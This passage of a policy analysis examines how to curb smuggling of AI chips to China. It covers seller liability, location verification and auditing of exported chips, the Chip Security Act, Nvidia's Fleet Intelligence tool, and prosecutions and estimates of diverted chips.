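Some people would go further and make sellers pay whenever their chips reach China, regardless of what they knew or how carefully they checked. A server maker that identified the end user, confirmed that the data center existed and was still deceived would then owe as much as one that never asked. The first company would learn little from the fine, because it had already done what a careful company would do.

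The usual argument for liability without fault is that it makes a company look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. A server maker that pays for every diverted server might find that a certain kind of order is likely to be diverted and stop accepting it. It would have less reason to look for such patterns if it paid only when it broke a rule.

The compromise is a defense for sellers that met a defined standard of care. Suppose 5% of orders worth $3 million each are diverted to China if nobody checks, and 1% if the seller spends $10,000 on checks. Suppose also that BIS discovers a quarter of the diverted orders and fines the seller the value of the sale.

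| Rule | Expected cost per order without checks | Expected cost per order with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | $37,500 | $17,500 ($10,000 for checks and $7,500 in fines) |
| Liability with a standard-of-care defense | $37,500 | $10,000 |

Checking costs a seller less than not checking under both rules, and the defense widens the gap. But the defense also removes any reason to do more than the standard requires, so smugglers would learn to set up customers that pass the required checks. BIS would have to keep updating the standard and deny the defense to anyone who knew about the diversion or ignored a red flag. Even so, the defense seems better than fining careful sellers, because BIS can write down most of the useful checks and has already published many of them.

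Small customers might suffer under either rule. If checks cost $10,000 per order regardless of size, a seller with a 10% profit margin would lose a third of its profit on a $300,000 server, but only about 3% on a $3 million order. Some sellers would stop serving hospitals and universities that want one machine. Similarly, after large money-laundering fines, banks closed the accounts of many charities and money transfer firms because vetting them cost more than the accounts brought in.

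BIS could reduce this problem by letting sellers share a verified customer's file, so a second seller doesn't have to repeat the verification. It could also require lighter checks for a customer's first server and fuller ones as its total purchases from all sellers grow. A bond might also help, since an unknown reseller could put up money instead of spending years building a reputation.

The most serious problem with liability without fault may be that it discourages self-reporting. At present, an honest server maker that learns its servers are in Shenzhen can tell BIS without admitting a violation, because it did not know they would end up there when it sold them. If it were liable anyway, the same report would admit a violation and could bring a penalty of up to $1.5 million on a $3 million sale, even with the discount for disclosure. Companies might prefer not to find out where their servers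 went, and BIS would then lose some of its best information.

A standard-of-care defense solves this problem for careful sellers, because they could report a diversion without being fined. BIS could also waive the whole fine for careless sellers who had not known about the diversion and promptly reported the missing servers. Whistleblower rewards would add pressure to report, because a manager who kept quiet would have to trust everyone else who knew to do the same. But if only the smugglers know where the servers went, a careless seller can still stay silent at little risk.

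## The case for checking where the chips are, whatever the seller intended

A careless seller can stay silent about missing servers only while nobody else looks for them. Some researchers therefore propose using inspections, or location reports from the chips themselves, to confirm regularly that exported chips are where the paperwork says they are. If the reseller in Kuala Lumpur sold ten servers for $3 million and they are not in the data center named on the order, BIS can tell that something has gone wrong without first working out whether the reseller was careless, deceived or in on the scheme.

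Location checks would also help honest resellers. Signed customer statements look much the same whether or not the reseller believed them, so they do little to clear a firm under suspicion. An inspection that finds all 80 of a customer's chips in their racks is far more convincing. A reseller with several years of such results would have a good case for larger orders, and officials could concentrate on resellers whose customers' chips were missing. Authorized importers and surety bonds would depend on the same checks.

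A single check provides only limited evidence, though. A chip that is in its rack in March may be gone by June. The owner of a missing chip may have scrapped it or moved it to another building without updating the records.

### How much BIS can check

BIS already sends officials to some buyers to confirm who has the goods and what they are doing with them. It makes about 1,500 of these end-use checks a year, according to Onni Aarne and Grunewald, while exporters ship millions of controlled items. Very few of the checks are likely to be routine inspections of AI chips. In March 2026, a single export control officer still covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, which include four of the five countries in the November 2026 rule.

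BIS has had trouble managing even the checks it already makes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general reported on BIS's checks in China and Hong Kong after shipment. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) explains that BIS managers did not consistently ensure that staff carried out these checks or that supervisors reviewed the results on time. The checks covered less than 1% of the items exported there each year. BIS agreed to the recommended changes, which include regular reports to its leaders on unfinished checks. The audit didn't measure how well BIS performs in Malaysia, but BIS isn't ready to run a much larger program by itself if it loses track of a small number of checks.

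The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources with that budget, so they favor methods that companies, private auditors or the chips themselves can carry out.

### Three ways to find a chip

At the start of an **on-site inspection**, the data center provides its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors count the servers, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the records and take time-stamped photographs.

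The comparison is hard because BIS's records show how much sellers have shipped to a customer over the years, not what the customer should have today. BIS's general recordkeeping rule does not require inventory logs, though BIS does require logs and twice-yearly reports from the data centers in its Validated End User program.

In a **random return request**, BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a registry, and the owner of each chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate by an established courier. Staff there would check that the chip was genuine and send it back. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time.

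Data centers already remove chips when they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, or roughly five chips. A few requests would add little to this work. If half of the Kuala Lumpur customer's 80 chips were gone, five requests would have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only four were gone, the chance would be about 23%, so the method is much better at finding bulk diversion than small losses. The method also depends on a registry of chips and owners that BIS doesn't have, and that foreign resellers would have to help keep current.

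**Delay-based location verification** relies on the limited speed of signals. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. The key shows which chip replied, and the time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometers from Singapore, and a chip there could reply to a Singapore server in a little over 3 milliseconds under ideal conditions. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the delay could come from distance or network congestion.

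This method can't distinguish one Kuala Lumpur data center from another, but export controls rarely need that much precision. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends it over GPS because it is harder to falsify. It would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100.

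Avellar and Grunewald rate all three methods "High" for effectiveness, meaning that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find them difficult to evade:

| Method | Effectiveness rating | Access it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | People can forge documents |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | An operator can fake the footage |
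| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, and staged visits |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry of chips |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Works only once the chip is online |

The two researchers based these ratings on judgment, not tests, and other specialists disagree with one of the ratings. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed the same options in *Tracking AI Chips*. They concluded that only physical inspections and timing checks met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the other methods, including having owners mail chips in, were not secure enough.

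The CSET researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. But the researchers think timing checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and are mainly useful for generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Both teams would use timing checks first and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

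### Paying private auditors to visit

Aarne and Grunewald want private companies to make most of the visits. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. BIS would also approve the auditor's inspection plan and could penalize the auditor for failing to carry it out. The auditors might be big accounting firms, or testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas.

BIS could require an audit as a condition of a license, or exempt audited exports from the license requirement. Morrison Foerster reports that most advanced chips bound for the five countries now require a license, so BIS could use either option there immediately. The exemption would probably appeal to a Singaporean data center that is losing clients to American rivals while it waits for approval.

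Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time officials could set up the program in two to five months, and that six to fourteen could run it. The auditors would make about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. This would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost.

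If q is the chance that an inspection detects the diversion in any one month, the chance of detecting it within six months is

1 − (1 − q)^6

This reaches 95% when q is about 39%, since 1 − 0.61^6 is about 0.95. Inspectors must therefore visit sites holding about 39% of the chips every month. To cover 390,000 chips in 70 visits, they must visit sites that have almost 5,600 chips on average. That is plausible for AI chips, many of which are in very large data centers, and Aarne and Grunewald assume that auditors would inspect larger sites more often.

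The calculation also assumes that visits are random and independent from month to month, that auditors know which chips should be there, and that they always notice if chips are missing.

A smuggler doesn't pick chips at random, however. If auditors spend most of their time at big sites, a small one is the better place from which to divert chips:

| Chance of detection each month | Chance within six months | Average time to detection |
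|---|---|---|
| 39% | 95% | 2.6 months |
| 20% | 74% | 5 months |
| 5% | 26% | 20 months |

Auditors could inspect small sites just as often, but this would be expensive for small customers. The estimate of $2.5 million for 840 visits a year is about $3,000 a visit, and a 39% chance of a visit each month means nearly five visits a year. The Kuala Lumpur customer would pay about $14,000 a year, or 0.5% of the price of its servers. A hospital with one $300,000 server would pay the same amount, which is almost 5% of the server's price each year. Timing checks or occasional return requests would make more sense for the hospital.

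Aarne and Grunewald call their cost estimate an upper bound because auditors would have reasons to find cheaper methods, which seems optimistic. A visit costing $3,000 leaves little money for foreign travel or opening servers, and auditors would need to spend more if they expected a determined effort to deceive them. But even at ten times the price, audits would cost only 0.05% of the chips' value.

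BIS could not do these checks with its current staff. At 840 visits a year per million chips, all 1,500 of its annual checks would cover about 1.8 million chips and leave none for any other product.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using whatever techniques are feasible and appropriate. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved its version in March 2026.

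The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody put the assurance in writing. But Nvidia has been building a similar system, so the industry's claim of infeasibility is hard to accept, at least for timing checks.

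In November, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill. It had not become law by early December.

The CSET researchers would let companies choose their own method and test the results before having BIS decide whether to mandate a particular one. They would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise the server maker, the distributor and the reseller could each assume that another company was keeping track.

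### What Nvidia now requires

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data center operators monitor their chips' health and see which country the chips are in. It was initially optional. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was also developing a feature that would locate chips using communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, starting with its Blackwell chips.

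Nvidia will now require foreign "neoclouds", which rent out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, surely a small fraction of those in use.

The requirement fits a company like Megaspeed fairly well, since Megaspeed rented out computing power. It does less about a front company posing as a manufacturer or research laboratory, because such a company is not a neocloud. Nvidia could extend the requirement to every foreign buyer of more than a few servers, but a buyer that plans to divert the chips won't install the software. Nvidia or BIS would therefore have to treat a missing report as a reason to investigate.

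Huang testified to the Senate on December 3 that Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Some sellers seem willing to accept tracking if it gets their customers approved. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asian hub in Malaysia. He complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, but said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval. One executive's opinion is weak evidence about resellers in general, but it suggests that BIS could offer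 them a better chance of approval in return for tracking.

### Inspectors who see what they are meant to see

A dishonest operator can prepare for an inspection, as people affiliated with Super Micro allegedly did with dummy servers. If auditors had a 39% chance of visiting each month and always noticed such deception, they would have a 95% chance of detecting it within six months. If they noticed it only half the time, that chance would fall to 73%.

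Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff members' credentials against the names submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for tampered labels. A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, but a powered-on chip can prove its identity with its secret key. Unannounced visits also leave less time to prepare. These precautions should defeat crude deception, but they make visits longer and more technical.

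Inspectors can also check a site properly and still miss chips that are somewhere else. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, once relied heavily on visits to sites that countries had declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that this reliance contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s. The agency then began to use a wider range of information about each country. For chips, that would mean comparing inspection results with customs records, tips and sales data to look for undeclared chips as well.

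Auditors rely on other people's paperwork even to know how many servers they should find. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises auditors to consider what incentives the people who supply such documents might have to mislead them.

### Auditors who want to keep their clients

Under the Aarne and Grunewald proposal, importers hire their own auditors, so an auditor that reports missing chips may lose a customer. Evidence from other industries suggests that this affects what auditors report. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories' working conditions and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before.

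BIS's power to penalize auditors is only a partial answer to lenient auditing, because BIS would first have to discover the leniency. A better solution comes from an experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors. In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

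BIS could copy this by charging importers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. If officials repeated 5% of the inspections, they would make 42 visits a year for every million chips, which even a small program could manage. Importers could no longer shop around for auditors, so the price of inspections might be higher, but at 0.005% of the chips' value, it could rise a lot and still be small by comparison.

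### Privacy and security

An inspector inside a data center may see its layout, its equipment and perhaps which customers it serves. A timing check shows only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of the server running the check, and nothing about the work the chip is doing.

Nvidia has raised a different concern, that hackers could exploit features for disabling a chip remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." This is a reasonable argument against kill switches, but a location check only requires a chip to reply to a message and does not have to let anyone turn the chip off.

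Foreign customers may still worry about what else the software can do. Nvidia has open-sourced Fleet Intelligence, which should help because outsiders can inspect the code. The CSET researchers also propose that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers. Nvidia would then not have to report on its own customers, and the arrangement might reassure customers that don't want their supplier watching their machines.

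BIS also can't determine from a chip's location who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A successful location check therefore shows that the reseller didn't send the chip to China, but the data center could still be renting it to a forbidden customer. To detect such rentals, Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors examine cloud companies' billing records and usage logs, a method they rate only "Medium."

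### Chips on the move

Timing checks don't work while a chip is in a box. A front company usually sends servers onward soon after they leave the seller, before anyone in the declared country has installed them, so the checks can't locate the chips during the period when much of the diversion happens.

American investigators have secretly put physical trackers in some shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can show investigators the route as it happens, but investigators need to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and it would be hard to track every order this way.

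A deadline would cover more shipments. BIS could require the buyer to install its servers and have every chip report within, say, 60 days of delivery. The Kuala Lumpur front company could still send its servers to Shenzhen in the first week, but it would miss the deadline, and an auditor could visit the declared data center the next day. Honest buyers would sometimes miss it too, because construction delays and power shortages can leave servers in a warehouse for months. They could ask for an extension and show an inspector the unopened boxes.

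About two months after the reseller's first order, the deadline would give the distributor a reason to hold the next one, though it would not bring back the servers that had already reached China. A network that wanted to keep smuggling would have to move as many chips as it could before then, and a cap on a new customer's first order would limit that number.

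## How much diversion is deliberate

When a buyer misses an installation deadline, BIS learns that the servers may be missing, but not whether the reseller was fooled or took part in the diversion. Which is more common matters for policy, because training does little to stop resellers that take part deliberately.

Nearly all smuggling is deliberate in the sense that somebody sends the chips to China, normally knowing where they are going. The disagreement is about the companies that handled the chips earlier. A smuggler's supplier may have joined in the scheme, been careless, or been deceived despite making every reasonable check. Better training would mainly help with the careless suppliers.

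### How many chips reached China

The most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI built two models of how much chip smuggling occurs, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

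The diversion model starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduce this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then scale it up to account for undetected schemes, assuming that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a median of 25%. (A note to the study gives the upper end as 60%.) The model's median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

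A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the model in effect treats a little under half of the alleged total as having reached China. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 160,000 at 80%. The rate is mostly a judgment, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also reasoned that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments.

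The resale model multiplies the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. The researchers then add an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor, which gives a median of 700,000 chips. They combine the two models by averaging random draws from each. A few very large draws raise the median of those averages, so the combined figure is close to the higher of the two models' estimates.

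Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000 chips. The estimates differ more in computing power, at 103,000 H100-equivalents for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were old A100s. The similar chip counts are weak corroboration, since Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the CNAS study.

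Neither study separates careless sellers from willful ones, and Epoch AI's figure omits one kind of honest mistake because it includes only chips that physically entered China. If a server maker misunderstood the rules and sold servers to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary in September 2025, and the servers are still in Singapore, the sale broke the law but adds nothing to the 660,000. Inadvertent violations could therefore be common without affecting the smuggling estimates.

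### The criminal cases

American prosecutors have brought at least six cases over AI chips since August 2025. Cases that the table lists as pending on a given date may have changed since then.

| Case | Accused, and their role in the chain | Value | Evidence of intent | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | Liaw and Chang, insiders at the server maker; Sun, a broker; Shao, who allegedly financed and placed orders | About $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted within weeks | False records; encrypted messages about destinations in China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are at large |
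| EarthMade (California) | Lui, owner of a reseller | More than $300 million | False documents naming permitted end users | Charges pending, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English (Georgia) | Would-be buyers using the names of Thai companies | $170 million order, never completed | Text messages about China; false certifications | Charges pending, May 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | Hsu and his company Hao Global, buyers; Yuan and Gong, owners or heads of technology firms | At least $160 million exported or nearly exported | Hsu's admission; alleged straw purchasers | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; charges against Yuan and Gong pending, December 2025 |
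| Janford (Florida) | Ho and Li, owners of a front company; Raymond, a supplier; Chen, an alleged co-conspirator | 400 A100 chips exported; $3.89 million received from China | Fake contracts; false destinations | Charges pending, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions (California) | Two people who ran the company | About 1,600 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's count | Alleged routing through Singapore and Malaysia | Charges pending, August 2025 |

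The table contains two sets of admissions. Alan Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Hsu and others "knowingly exported and attempted to export" the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. His plea is solid evidence, but it covers few chips. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China, less than 1% of the total in its list of alleged cases. Willy Sun's plea in the Super Micro case concerns a far larger scheme.

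The rest of the evidence is allegation, some of it detailed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes the other two Gatekeeper defendants as the chief executive of a Virginia IT services company and the owner of a New York technology company. In the Janford case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) that Brian Raymond used his Alabama electronics company to supply chips he knew were bound for China. Investigators stopped two further exports, which would have included ten supercomputers.

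Greg Lui's company, EarthMade, looks most like the resellers that worry enforcers, except that it was in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to send servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. In one alleged order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Malaysia. An alleged accomplice later told an official there that a buyer in China had received them. Prosecutors haven't said who made the servers.

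By December 2026, EconoTimes had counted 14 defendants across five American cases, with guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. That ruling shows that even cases with apparently strong evidence of intent can be weakened in court.

Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people on August 24, alleging that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. The case shows that a foreign government will sometimes prosecute people whom American prosecutors would struggle to reach.

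### Super Micro

In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Steven Chang and Sun, an outside broker. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Prosecutors didn't name the company, but its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that all three were associated with it and that it was not a defendant.

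The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Super Micro as though the company would use them. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and then to China without a license. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

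As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and to undermine the audits. Prosecutors also say the conspirators used false records and staged inspections to deceive the company's auditors and, later, Commerce Department officials.

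If this is true, more training for the compliance staff would have made little difference. They had already noticed a strange order and stopped it, as a good course teaches, and then a board member helped restart the shipments. Cutting off small resellers would not have stopped the insiders either, although it might have forced them to find another customer to name on the paperwork.

Charles Liang, Super Micro's chief executive, has said that the defendants deceived the company too. Super Micro cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. Because the investigation also covers the company's trade compliance program, its findings could help show whether the company was careless, as well as whether crimes were committed. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying, which is close to one of BIS's red flags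 for AI chips. Managers who had no part in the scheme may still have had good reason to ask where $2.5 billion of servers was going.

Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 and is due in court in May 2027. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a willful scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part.

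On December 8, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao to the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They also allege that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List two weeks earlier. Shao allegedly financed server purchases and used his own companies to hide who wanted the servers. He is a Chinese citizen and a fugitive, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), and one of his companies allegedly develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

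*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) says the case is apparently the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part.

The new charges also complicate Epoch AI's count, which treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, because the same people may have supplied both buyers. If some servers appear in both totals, the sum of alleged diversion is too high.

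### Honest sellers and willful buyers

A buyer can willfully violate export controls even when the seller does not. According to The Wire China, court documents in Operation Gatekeeper show that Hsu placed a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for Nvidia boards carrying 2,400 chips. A company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo presumably saw only the second payment, and it is not among the defendants. We can learn a good deal about Hsu from these transactions, but almost nothing about how carefully Lenovo checked him.

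In the Georgia case, the checks worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips. Tommy English, who claimed to represent a Thai company, certified that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million toward the $170 million price. In January 2024 he asked the hardware company to add two associates to an email thread about its compliance review. The hardware company replied that one associate's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip maker then could not verify the end user in Thailand. Neither this sale nor an order for 500 more servers under another Thai company's name went through.

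Prosecutors have unusually direct evidence of intent in this case. When Matthew Kelly drafted a message seeking new partners, Stanley Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA," and explained that mentioning China would attract the US government's attention.

Training can help even if every smuggler acts on purpose, because an alert employee at an honest company can stop a determined buyer. Stopping even one order can matter, since one order in the Georgia case was worth more than all the chips in Operation Gatekeeper. Training is much less promising against a seller that wants the order to go through, as Lui, Raymond and the Super Micro insiders allegedly did.

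### What the civil settlements add

BIS can fine a company without proving fault, so its civil settlements should reveal more about mistakes than criminal cases do. However, the largest recent settlements do not concern AI chips. Applied Materials settled over chipmaking equipment, Cadence over chip design technology, and Bosch over sensors and software.

The three cases suggest that large companies break export rules for different reasons. Bosch lacked expertise, Applied Materials used the wrong legal test, and Cadence kept selling despite many warning signs about its buyer. If AI chip sellers resemble this group, inability to follow the rules is a real problem, and training or outside help could reduce it.

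The Applied Materials and Cadence cases may not closely resemble those of server makers that sell through distributors. Applied Materials and Cadence dealt directly with their Chinese customers and had to work out whether the law allowed the sale. A server maker that sells through a distributor more often doesn't know who the customer is, because someone further down the chain has hidden it. Training on the rules would help more with mistakes about the law than with mistakes about the customer.

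The published settlements also leave out many of the smallest mistakes. A $252 million settlement makes headlines, but there may be no public record of a reseller that misclassifies one server, reports it and gets a warning.

### Why prosecutions can't give the share

The criminal cases have a more serious bias because prosecutors choose cases in which they can prove willfulness. A seller that asked no questions and wrote nothing down is unlikely to be prosecuted, even if it let many chips through.

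Suppose smugglers diverted 1,000 orders, and prosecutors charged the seller in 5% of the orders where the seller took part knowingly and in none where the seller was careless. If sellers took part knowingly in 900 of the orders, there would be 45 prosecutions. If they did so in only 100, there would be five. Every prosecuted seller would be a willful violator in both situations. Nobody can calculate the willful share from the number of prosecutions without knowing how many orders smugglers diverted and how often prosecutors charge willful sellers. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't solve this problem, because its diversion model is based largely on the same cases and doesn't distinguish between willful and careless sellers.

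The public record also contains little evidence about the companies that exclusion and training are mainly meant for. A small reseller in Kuala Lumpur, for example, is hard to charge whether it is careless or crooked. Most of the people in the table lived or did business in the United States, where the FBI could arrest them, though Chang and Shao remain at large.

The cases are also old by the time they become public. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that most investigations take years to develop, and the conduct in the table began as early as 2023. If sellers have become more careful since BIS published its red flags in May 2025, a larger share of today's diversion may depend on willful ones. Or honest sellers may be making more mistakes as the rules grow more complicated. It will be some time before prosecutions show whether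 either is true.

### A few large schemes

The cases are more useful for finding out how many chips a few willful people can move. Two of the twelve alleged cases in Epoch AI's list, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89% of the computing power. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and big schemes are probably easier to find than small ones, so the true concentration may be lower. But it would have to be much lower for small violators to matter as much as large ones.

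This is why most violators can be careless even when willful violators divert most of the chips. Suppose 95 careless resellers each let one eight-chip server go to China in a year, and five willful ones each divert 2,000 chips. The careless resellers make up 95% of the violators but supply only 7% of the diverted chips. A training program that fixed all 95 would greatly reduce the number of violations but barely reduce the number of chips reaching China.

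The Super Micro case also gives a rough lower limit on the share of smuggled chips that a seller's own people knowingly helped to divert. The limit depends on how much of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China:

| Servers that reached China | H100-equivalents | Share of Epoch AI's 660,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $510 million that prosecutors specify | About 29,000 | 4% |
| Half of the $2.5 billion | About 70,000 | 11% |
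| All of it | About 141,000 | 21% |

The EarthMade allegations would add only about one percentage point, since $300 million buys roughly 8,500 chips at the price of Lui's 27 servers if each server holds eight. These figures are lower limits because undiscovered schemes could also involve willful sellers, but they hold only if the allegations are true. They leave at least three quarters of the estimated total unexplained, and careless sellers could have supplied anywhere from hardly any to most of that remainder.

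Bulk buyers probably moved a good part of the unexplained chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, and its list of alleged cases covers about 157,000 of them. Moving the other 309,000 one eight-chip server at a time would take nearly 39,000 orders, or about 53 a day for two years. The many small vendors whom journalists found in China are consistent with bulk buying, because a bulk smuggler can split a large shipment among them. An honest seller also has the most reason and the most money to check bulk orders, as in the Georgia case.

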